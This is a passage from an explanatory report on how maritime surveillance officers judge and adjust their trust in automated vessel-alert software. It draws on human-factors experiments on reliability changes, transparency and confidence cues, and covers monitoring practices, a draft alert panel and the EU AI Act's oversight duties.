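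This assumption is also dangerous for an experienced officer. Suppose the software has been right about 900 of 1,000 alerts when a cyberattack reduces its reliability to 50 percent. After 40 more alerts, 20 of them wrong, a learner with this model would still estimate 88 percent (ignoring p and q). A learner using a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03 would estimate about 62 percent on average, regardless of how many alerts came before the attack.

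The poor result does not mean that Bayesian reasoning is unsuitable. Giving every outcome equal weight makes the best use of the evidence if reliability is constant, but a Bayesian learner who allows for changes would give recent outcomes more weight, much as the participants did.

### How much individuals differed

The two-speed model was the best overall, but it did not describe everyone. For 83 percent of participants, one model fitted clearly better than the others. The table shows, for each model, the largest share of these participants that it described best in any one condition.

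| Model | How the person forms an estimate | Largest share in any condition |
|---|---|---|
| Two-speed delta rule | Uses a slow average, but switches to a fast one after a sharp change | 48% |
| No learning | Keeps the same estimate throughout | 47% |
| Stepwise change | Keeps an estimate until it seems clearly wrong, then starts again from recent evidence | 37% |
| One recalled experience | Recalls a single past outcome, usually a recent one | 26% |
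| Simple delta rule | Uses one average that favours recent outcomes | 22% |
| Latest outcome or average | Uses either the latest outcome or the average of all | 17% |
| Fixed reliability (Bayesian) | Gives all outcomes equal weight | 9% |
| Matching sequences | Recalls what followed the same sequence of outcomes before | 4% |

In the group whose automation fell from 90 to 70 percent reliability for 40 contacts and then recovered, 47 percent of participants showed no learning. Some may not have noticed the drop, and others may not have been trying to follow the automation at all. Either way, a supervisor cannot assume that every officer will react to a moderate drop in reliability.

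The experiments lasted 160 contacts at most. Strickland and colleagues suggest that with long experience, operators may become more confident in their estimates and revise them only after a notable event, which is closer to the stepwise model. If so, experienced officers may ignore a few scattered errors that would make a newcomer cautious.

Personality and background don't reliably predict how someone will react. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted people into types by how their trust in automation changed with experience, then used personal characteristics to predict each person's type with 70 percent accuracy. That is not accurate enough to be a good basis for deciding who needs closer supervision. The officer's own record of estimates and decisions is more direct evidence.

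### Noticing a loss that nobody announces

An officer's estimate of the software's reliability may drift downwards without the officer concluding that the software has a fault. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, examined how far reliability must fall, unannounced, before people report a decline. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 participants checked an automated system's judgements about scratches on smartphone screens. Participants first learned how reliable the system was, usually over 60 trials. During the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and participants pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had declined. Each participant completed 12 of these scenarios.

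Tan and colleagues then estimated the loss at which half of participants would have reported a failure by a given trial.

| Trials so far | Loss needed, starting from 75% reliability | Loss needed, starting from 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

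The experiment included no loss above 10 points, so the figures for 20 trials and the first figure for 40 are extrapolations. The difference between the two starting levels is statistically clear only at 80 and 100 trials, when people needed a larger loss before they reported a failure in the more reliable system. Tan and colleagues suggest that high reliability at the start leads people to dismiss early errors as chance.

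People reported more failures that had not happened when the system was less reliable, so their lower threshold for that system does not mean they detected its decline better. The published coefficients give a typical participant about a 31 percent chance of reporting a failure within 100 trials when the system had stayed at 75 percent reliability, but only a 9 percent chance when it had stayed at 90 percent. When reliability had really fallen by 5 points, the chances were 68 and 55 percent. The loss therefore raised the chance of a report by 37 points for the less reliable system and by 46 points for the more reliable one. This makes sense, because a drop from 90 to 85 percent increases errors by half, whereas a drop from 75 to 70 percent increases them by only a fifth.

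Simply counting errors would not have worked much better. If errors occur at random, someone who reports a failure after 15 or more errors in 100 trials will do so 7 percent of the time at 90 percent reliability and 54 percent of the time at 85 percent. These figures are close to the participants' 9 and 55 percent, so much of the difficulty is that 100 trials reveal little about a 5-point drop. But *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that, in a virtual reality task with a robot, people's observations of changes in reliability diverged from what probability predicts.

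Individuals differed widely here too. After 100 trials with reliability down from 90 to 85 percent, the fitted model puts the chance of having pressed the button at 16 percent for a participant one standard deviation less inclined than average to press it, and at 89 percent for one who is one standard deviation more inclined.

The participants knew that the system might become less reliable, were asked to watch for this, and checked every output. A watch officer can properly check far fewer alerts and may never learn whether many of them were correct. Officers will therefore usually notice a small drop in reliability late, if at all.

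### Trust when reliability rises or falls

Software can also become more reliable, for example after a repair or an update, and people may be slow to benefit. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to judge whether an image shown briefly was mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an automated system. Over 300 trials, the system's reliability fell from 100 to 50 percent for one group and rose from 50 to 100 percent for another. Participants knew that the reliability might vary, but nobody told them when or how it changed.

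Trust started high and then declined in the group with falling reliability. It also declined in the group with rising reliability, even though the advice was perfect by the end. This second group's answers still became more accurate as the system improved, so its members must have used at least some of the advice they said they trusted less.

In a second experiment, the advice's reliability started at 70 percent and reached 100 percent halfway through. Trust rose with reliability this time, but that did not prevent disuse. Participants' accuracy stayed between 80 and 85 percent throughout, although copying the advice would have made every answer right in the second half. Rittenberg and colleagues recruited this second group separately, so the comparison between starting at 50 and at 70 percent is weaker than a randomised one.

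Participants received no feedback on whether the advice was correct, which made it hard to notice when the advice became more reliable. Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question and can judge the advice only by whether it matches their own answer. Advice that is right half the time will match in 50 percent of cases. Perfect advice will match in only 70 percent, so it will seem wrong to this person in the other 30 percent.

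Feedback alone may not solve the problem, however. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes a later experiment in which participants immediately saw how well they had done. The system's initial reliability affected their trust, but when its reliability later changed, their accuracy followed the change and their trust still did not.

Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only when it is reliable enough. A watch floor can follow this advice by running new software for several weeks without showing its alerts to officers, while an evaluator checks a sample of them. Officers cannot benefit from correct alerts during that time. The experiments do not establish 70 percent reliability as a safe starting point for every officer and task.

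### Periodic cases with known answers

Since officers are likely to miss small losses in reliability, the watch floor needs other ways to detect them. One way is to test the software regularly on cases with known answers. Suppose it is tested on 20 cases a week and is normally right on about 90 percent of them. If the watch floor investigates whenever the software makes five or more errors, it will investigate needlessly about twice a year. A drop to 70 percent will trigger an investigation in 76 percent of weeks, but a drop to 85 percent will do so in only 17 percent. A single test would need about 250 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the smaller drop.

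The software can process recorded cases overnight without taking up officers' time. Establishing the right answers takes most of the effort. If an expert needs half an hour per case to compare tracks with satellite images and port records, 250 cases will take 125 hours.

A test set can also become outdated. Cases recorded at Bab el-Mandeb before August 2026 would contain few ships reacting to the blockade, so software could keep passing the test while raising hundreds of false alarms about real traffic. The watch floor should replace some cases with recent ones every month, but keep the others so it can compare results over time.

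Adding simulated vessels to the live display tests the officers as well, and shows whether they find a suspicious vessel that raises no alert. But an officer might send a patrol to a ship that does not exist, or dismiss a real alert as another test. A second person has to know which vessels are simulated and be ready to intervene, and any calculation of the predictive value from the log must exclude those vessels.

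### Monitoring the incoming data

Data problems often appear before anyone knows whether the alerts were correct. The system can count AIS messages from each receiver, impossible jumps in position, ships that stop transmitting at the same time, and radar echoes that match no AIS position. A sudden increase in ships that stop transmitting together may reveal jamming within minutes, whereas confirming enough false alerts to notice a loss of reliability could take days.

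These checks produce false alarms too. If the system tests 20 such measures every hour, and each test gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, officers will receive about five false alarms a day. Reducing the rate to 0.1 percent leaves about one every two days, but the checks will then miss smaller problems.

Slow changes are harder to detect. If the system compares today's data only with last week's, a radar whose bearings drift slightly each week will never seem unusual. Comparing the radar's measurements with the known positions of lighthouses or other fixed objects would expose the drift.

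Monitoring the data cannot show whether the alerts are right. At Bab el-Mandeb, it would have detected the fall in traffic, but it would not have shown whether the software still interpreted ships' behaviour correctly. A forged AIS track with a believable speed and route may pass every check. A warning about the data is therefore a reason to test the software on recent cases, but the software may be performing badly even without a warning.

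### Weaker alerts when data degrade

While data are poor, the software can make weaker claims. *When AI adds noise, safety runs aground* argues that a system should show its uncertainty in operational terms and adjust its guidance to match. For example, an alert could read "AIS unreliable in this area, check by radar" instead of "suspected identity fraud". The article proposes this as a design principle and does not report a test of it.

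Some invented figures illustrate the possible benefit. The higher alert threshold described earlier produced 17 alerts per watch, 7 of them correct. Suppose jamming adds 50 false alarms, which reduces the predictive value from 41 to 10 percent. An officer who needs ten minutes per alert can check 48 of the 67 alerts per watch, and will find about 5 of the 7 suspicious vessels if he or she checks them in random order. Suppose also that radar independently supports 20 of the alerts, including 6 of the correct ones. If the software gives these 20 full priority and lowers the priority of the others, the officer can find 6 suspicious vessels in 200 minutes.

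The drawback is that the seventh vessel is now among the weaker alerts and may get away. A smuggler could also exploit the rule by jamming the area so that the software gives less weight to the alert about the smuggler's own ship. The watch floor can reduce this risk by treating jamming as a reason to look more closely at the area, with a patrol or a satellite image if the location is important enough.

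The absence of an alert also means less when the data are poor. If only the alerts become weaker, the officer may still assume that unflagged ships are harmless. The chart should therefore mark the whole area that the software can no longer monitor properly. These measures depend on detecting the problem, and forged data that look normal will change neither the alerts nor the chart.

### A rehearsed return to manual work

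Officers sometimes do better without the advice. In the earlier example of an operator who is right 80 percent of the time alone, advice stopped helping once its reliability fell below 80 percent. Below that limit, this operator should work alone until someone has corrected the fault. If the limit is set in advance, the officer doesn't have to work it out during a busy watch.

However, manual work cannot replace software that sorts thousands of ships. An officer who looked at one track a minute would get through only 480 of 10,000 in an eight-hour watch. The plan has to set out which waters come first (such as a port approach or a cable route), who can be called in to help, and which areas will go unwatched.

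Officers also need to practise their fallback methods. The marine insurer Gard warns in *AIS-assisted collisions* (2026) that over-reliance on AIS may contribute to some incidents, and at Fedje, as described earlier, VTS operators had come to plot fewer vessels by hand. In a drill, an instructor can remove AIS and the alerts from a simulated display and ask an officer to plot radar echoes, call ships and report what remains uncertain. Tsipursky, in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, proposes practising a subtler case, in which an AI tool labels a vessel as routine but a junior officer's observation contradicts it. The article is an opinion piece and does not establish how much such drills improve performance.

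A two-hour monthly drill for 20 officers takes 40 working hours a month, not counting the time of the instructor or the colleagues who keep the real watch. It may also teach the wrong skill, because officers who know that the software will fail at ten o'clock practise working without it but don't practise noticing that it has failed. Some drills should therefore start without warning, with a gradual fault, and others should contain no fault, because officers also need to learn when to keep using the software.

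Officers need stronger evidence than a routine weekly test before they start relying on the software again. Software that was still 70 percent reliable would make fewer than five errors in 20 cases about a quarter of the time. In a test of 60 cases that allows up to 10 errors, it would pass only about 1 percent of the time, while software restored to 90 percent reliability would pass about 97 percent of the time. For the first few watches after the software passes, officers can answer a sample of cases before seeing its advice, so that a supervisor can check whether they are still rejecting correct advice because of errors the software no longer makes.

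## Telling operators how reliable the advice is

An officer who learns about software only from its alerts may need weeks of outcomes to estimate its reliability well, and has to start again after every major update. The watch floor can shorten this process in four ways, each of which involves sharing information it already has about the software.

| Information | Example | What it lets the officer do that experience alone does not |
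|---|---|---|
| **Overall percentage** | "30 percent of these alerts are correct." | Start the first watch with a realistic estimate |
| **Reliability by condition** | "40 percent are correct in calm weather, 15 percent in storms." | Adjust before a storm rather than after a run of false alerts |
| **Confidence for each piece of advice** | "Confidence in this alert: low." | Distinguish between two alerts that look the same |
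| **Grounds for the advice** | "AIS stopped at 02:14, while six ships nearby kept reporting." | Look for the mistake in this particular alert |

### An overall percentage

People often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and so overreact to its errors. Telling them the system's true reliability helps only partly, since participants' starting estimates in the third ship-identification experiment were still low.

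Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, tested what happens when people are told the wrong reliability figure. Participants did two tasks at once with automation that was 75 percent reliable. The researchers told one group that it was 90 percent reliable, another 75 percent and a third 60 percent. One experiment lasted two days and the other four.

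At first, participants expected the level of reliability the researchers had told them. Those who had been told too high a figure lowered their estimates with experience, and after the first day these no longer differed from the true reliability. Those who had been told too low a figure continued to underestimate reliability throughout both experiments. The three groups differed little in how they used the automation, so a wrong belief about reliability did not clearly lead to misuse or disuse here.

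A supervisor who understates reliability to keep officers alert may therefore give them a lasting false impression without making them check more carefully. A figure that was accurate when given can have the same effect if a repair later makes the system more reliable. The supervisor should update the figure as soon as tests confirm the improvement.

An officer who is told accurately what percentage of alerts are correct still does not know which ones to doubt. If the figure is 30 percent, the officer knows that most alerts are false but has no reason to check one before another.

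### Reliability by condition

A breakdown of reliability by condition gives the officer such a reason, but one person rarely sees enough cases to work out that breakdown alone. Suppose an officer has seen the outcomes of ten storm alerts, six of them correct. The true share of correct alerts in storms could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 percent. If the whole watch floor has recorded 200 such alerts, 120 of them correct, the range narrows to 53 to 67 percent.

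*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a submarine periscope experiment. The researchers recruited 98 students and analysed the results of 93. Each student viewed 96 images of ships and judged whether each was a warship or a merchant ship and which of eight directions it was heading. A system called SAM gave both answers, which the student accepted or replaced. The screen then showed whether the student was right.

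SAM was right about 50 percent of the images overall, but knowing this would hardly help a student decide whether to accept a particular answer. It was right about all images in clear weather, half of those in haze and none of those in fog. It was also right about 67 percent of near ships and 33 percent of distant ones, so in haze it must have been right about every near ship and wrong about every distant one. A student who accepted SAM's answers in clear weather and for near ships in haze, and rejected all others, would have avoided all misuse and disuse.

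Carter and colleagues told every student that SAM worked well in clear weather, poorly in haze and even worse in fog, especially at long range. Students who heard SAM speak in a monotone still fell well short of the perfect rule. Their sensitivity (d′) in telling SAM's correct answers from its wrong ones was 2.06, which corresponds to about 85 percent correct decisions if both kinds of error are equally common. The warning did not state the rule exactly, and students could also judge the ship for themselves. Because everyone received the warning, the experiment does not show how much it helped.

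Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, varied what people learned about a system's limits. They showed 418 members of the UK public 15 assessments of skin lesions by an AI system. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the result. Before the assessments, one group saw no examples, while three others saw examples of confident assessments, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the result.

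Participants who learned about this weakness trusted individual assessments more than those who had seen no examples, with average scores of about 73 and 67 out of 100. How well trust matched the system's performance differed between these two groups on only three of six measures. The group that saw both kinds of example but was not told about the weakness did not differ clearly from either group, so the examples may have caused part of the effect. Disclosing a limitation may also make a system seem more honest, and so raise trust when the disclosure ought to make people cautious.

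Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants were never told the correct diagnosis, so they had little to learn from. Ventura and colleagues also found that calibration depended much more on which set of cases a person saw than on the introduction. This is partly because they measured calibration as the distance between a person's rating and the system's performance. Someone who gave every assessment 70 points would seem well calibrated on a set where the system was right 70 percent of the time and badly calibrated on a harder one. Participants rated the assessments but did not accept or reject them, so the study cannot show whether knowing the system's limits prevents misuse.

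A general warning such as "less reliable in bad weather" gives watch operators little help. A specific instruction is easier to act on, such as "beyond 12 nautical miles in heavy rain, most of these alerts are false, so check the radar echo first".

### The grounds for the advice

When the software shows its reasoning, the officer can compare it with the evidence. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested this with a task about uninhabited vehicles, such as drones. In each trial, participants chose which of two vehicles to send on a mission. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, and correct these values for factors such as rain on the route. An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle. When its proposal was wrong, it had left out a factor or miscalculated that factor's effect.

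The more transparent display showed a symbol for each factor in the Recommender's calculation and the number added or subtracted for it. If the map showed rain but the calculation had no rain symbol, participants could spot the mistake before making their decision, which experience with the Recommender would not have let them do.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 participants either this display or one that showed only the final scores. The Recommender was 65 percent reliable for half the participants and 90 percent reliable for the rest. Each participant made 120 decisions and judged each time whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

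When participants saw only the final scores, they handled correct advice worse if the Recommender was less reliable, by 1.06 standard deviations. When they saw the full calculation, this difference largely disappeared. Overall, showing the full calculation raised the share of correct advice that participants handled properly from 88 to 94 percent and cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented low reliability from causing disuse. But to handle advice "properly", participants had to both accept it and correctly judge its information. A participant who accepted the right vehicle but overlooked a harmless mistake in the calculation counted as a failure, so the results overstate how much correct advice people rejected.

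The full calculation did not prevent misuse. Participants shown the full calculation rejected 76 percent of wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender but only 65 percent from the more reliable one, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. They may have stopped reading the more reliable Recommender's calculation closely because it was usually right. But it is not clear that the full calculation made misuse worse, because the more reliable Recommender gave wrong advice at most 12 times and participants who saw only its final scores rejected a similar share, 67 percent.

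In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used a similar task with 131 students and a Recommender that was right 75 percent of the time. Each student made 100 decisions with the full calculation and 100 with a display that showed only the importance the Recommender assigned to each property of the vehicles. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

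| | Importance only | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Joint accuracy | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Students accepted more correct advice, by 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations, and their sensitivity rose by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations. They had been right about 83 percent of the time in 20 practice trials without the Recommender. Compared with that rough baseline, the Recommender improved accuracy only when it showed its calculation.

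Tatasciore and colleagues also measured a stronger bias towards agreeing with the Recommender, by 0.45 to 0.63 standard deviations. Students still rejected about the same share of wrong advice, 72 percent with one display and 73 percent with the other. They became better at telling right advice from wrong, but only because they accepted more of the right advice. On a watch floor, the same change would mean that officers dismiss fewer real smugglers but send out just as many wasted patrols. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which participants with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice.

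The participants in these experiments could check everything on one screen. An officer can check a statement such as "six ships nearby kept reporting" on the chart, but can check "pattern resembles earlier smuggling" only if the display also shows the earlier cases.

### Confidence in each piece of advice

In the same experiment, 67 of the students also saw a label that rated the Recommender's advice as "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They knew that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent confidence, and the labels were accurate. The students accepted advice more readily when the label was "highly confident".

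| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 36% | 26% |
| Time for a correct decision | 10.3 seconds | 12.0 seconds |

Overall, these students did no better than the 64 who saw no labels. The effect of the labels also did not depend on transparency, so a warning of low confidence did not help students make better use of the full calculation.

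The results suggest why there was so little to gain. Based on the table, students were right about 88 percent of the time when the Recommender was highly confident and 82 percent when it was somewhat confident, for an average of 85 percent. If they had copied all the highly confident advice and changed nothing else, they would have averaged 86 percent, so copying would have helped them mainly by saving time.

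Time matters more when people have other work. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier experiments where graded alarms did help, participants had a second task. They also describe McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) study of pilots flying in icing conditions. The advice was right 89 percent of the time when confidence was high and 25 percent when it was low. Pilots who saw the confidence level were less likely to follow wrong advice, but some of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

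Carter and colleagues found a much larger benefit in the periscope experiment. For one group, SAM's voice fell at the end of an answer to signal certainty and rose, as in a question, to signal uncertainty. If SAM gave the right type of ship but the wrong heading, only the heading sounded uncertain. A second group heard the same rising and falling tones at random, and a third heard the monotone.

Sensitivity was 4.54 with the meaningful tones, 2.16 with random tones and 2.06 with the monotone. If both kinds of error are equally common, these values correspond to about 99, 86 and 85 percent correct decisions. The paper's averages for parts of the session do not match these overall figures, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the meaningful tones did much better in both sets of figures. Whether the screen showed a humanlike robot or a camera lens made no difference.

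These tones were never wrong, so a student only had to accept every answer without a rising tone and correct the marked part of the others. The result shows that people can use a precise warning, even from a system that is right only half the time, but they might not do as well with software that sometimes gives a wrong answer without a warning.

### Why the ship collision-avoidance study found no benefit

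Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested a less precise warning. In their second experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship away from another vessel, helped by an aid that recommended turning left or right. They had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose. Half also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage.

| Difficulty | Displayed confidence | Share of advice that was right |
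|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% |

Students who saw the confidence accepted 75 percent of the recommended turns, compared with 72 percent for the others. The differences in acceptance, trust and how far the two ships stayed apart were not statistically significant. With about 28 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

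The results differed partly because the confidence figures covered too narrow a range. They varied by 15 percentage points, while the true reliability varied by 41. A student who was 85 percent sure that left was the correct turn would reject advice to turn right shown with 78 percent confidence, although advice at that level was always correct. A student who was 62 percent sure would accept advice shown with 67 percent confidence, although it was correct only 59 percent of the time. SAM's tones, by contrast, completely separated correct answers from wrong ones.

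The students also could not use the number to find the error, because "67 percent" did not show whether the aid had misjudged the other ship's course or its own turn. A periscope student who heard a rising tone on the heading, by contrast, knew to look at the heading again. The periscope students had also practised until they could recognise the tones correctly.

Finally, the navigators may have learned little from the number. Across both groups, they accepted 81 percent of recommendations in easy situations and 64 percent in hard ones. They could see that two ships would pass close to each other, and each result showed them whether the aid had been right.

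Pharmer and colleagues had more success when they explained the aid's reasoning in advance. In their first experiment, 72 students learned that the aid took the collision regulations into account, including the rule that normally favours turning right to pass behind the other ship. They accepted 61 percent of correct advice to turn left, compared with 48 percent in an earlier study, and 68 percent of wrong advice, compared with 85 percent. However, the aid in the earlier study did not take the regulations into account, so the improvement may have come from the new aid instead of the explanation. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the ships were safer, first reporting an improvement over the earlier study and later reporting none.

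### A draft alert panel

For a suspicious vessel, the evidence favours a panel that shows the operator reasons they can check and how reliable the advice is in the present conditions. The figures in this draft are invented.

| Item | Text on the panel | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | "AIS silent since 02:14. The crew may have switched it off." | Says what the alert means, so that the officer does not read it as proof of smuggling |
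| **Urgency** | "Last seen 6 nautical miles from a cable, heading towards it at 9 knots. Could reach it by 02:54." | Shows whether there is time for a satellite image or only for a radio call |
| **Past reliability** | "In these waters, with normal reception, 18 of 60 checked alerts were correct (30%, plausible range 20–43%)." | Gives the predictive value for this type of alert and these conditions, and shows how much evidence supports it |
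| **Grounds** | "Six ships within 10 nautical miles kept reporting." | Lets the officer check on the chart that reception had not failed |
| **Reasons for doubt** | "This ship's transmitter failed for five hours on 3 September." | Counters the bias towards agreeing that one-sided grounds could strengthen |
| **Data quality** | "AIS reception normal. Radar coverage ends 2 nautical miles west of the last position." | Tells the officer that an empty radar screen to the west proves nothing |
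| **Evidence not used** | "Radar echo, radio call and satellite image not yet checked." | Directs the officer to evidence that may not share the software's error |
| **Decision** | "Accept", "Dismiss" and "Need more evidence", with none selected in advance | Avoids making acceptance the easiest choice and gives the log a clear record |

The panel does not show a confidence percentage for each alert. The watch floor could mark alerts "higher" or "lower" confidence if tests showed that, for example, 45 percent of "higher" alerts and 10 percent of "lower" alerts were correct. The marks would help a busy officer choose which alert to open first. They should not replace the grounds for the alert, and officers should not dismiss "lower" alerts unopened, since one in ten would be correct.

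Eight items also take time to read. When officers have a few minutes to act on an anchor alert, the panel could show the claim, the urgency and a button for the radio call first, with the rest below. Before using either version, the watch floor should test officers on the same cases with and without the added information and count the wrong alerts they accept in each condition.

### What the EU AI Act requires

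The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) will make stating accuracy a legal duty for some surveillance software. Articles 13 to 15 apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and their main duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum percentage. It also requires the provider to state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. The law does not require a confidence figure for each alert, and it requires information that helps explain an output only where the system can provide it.

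Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A warning about this bias in a manual might satisfy the wording, but the experiments on general warnings give little reason to expect it to change decisions.

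Most of the high-risk categories relevant to surveillance concern people, not ships, so the purpose of the software decides whether these duties apply.

| Use | Do Articles 13 to 15 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A navy uses the software only for defence | No | The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| A coast guard receives alerts about drifting ships or AIS gaps | Probably not | The alerts assess the behaviour of ships |
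| Police profile a captain or crew members to detect smuggling | Yes | Profiling people to detect crime is a listed law-enforcement use |
| A border agency assesses the security risk posed by people arriving by boat | Yes | This is a listed border-control use |
| A VTS centre monitors ordinary traffic | Probably not | The list of critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not sea traffic |
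| Software protects an undersea data cable | Unclear | The list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure |
| Certified equipment on a ship warns of collisions | Not directly | A separate EU law covers marine equipment |

One program can fall into several rows. If a navy shares its software with police who use it to profile crews, the defence exclusion does not cover the police use. A coast guard that adds the captain's criminal record to a ship's risk score may move from assessing ships to profiling people.

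None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as law enforcement and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Anyone buying software for a watch floor before then can still write the same requirements into the contract. They can also ask for the predictive value of each type of alert, which the Act does not specifically mention.
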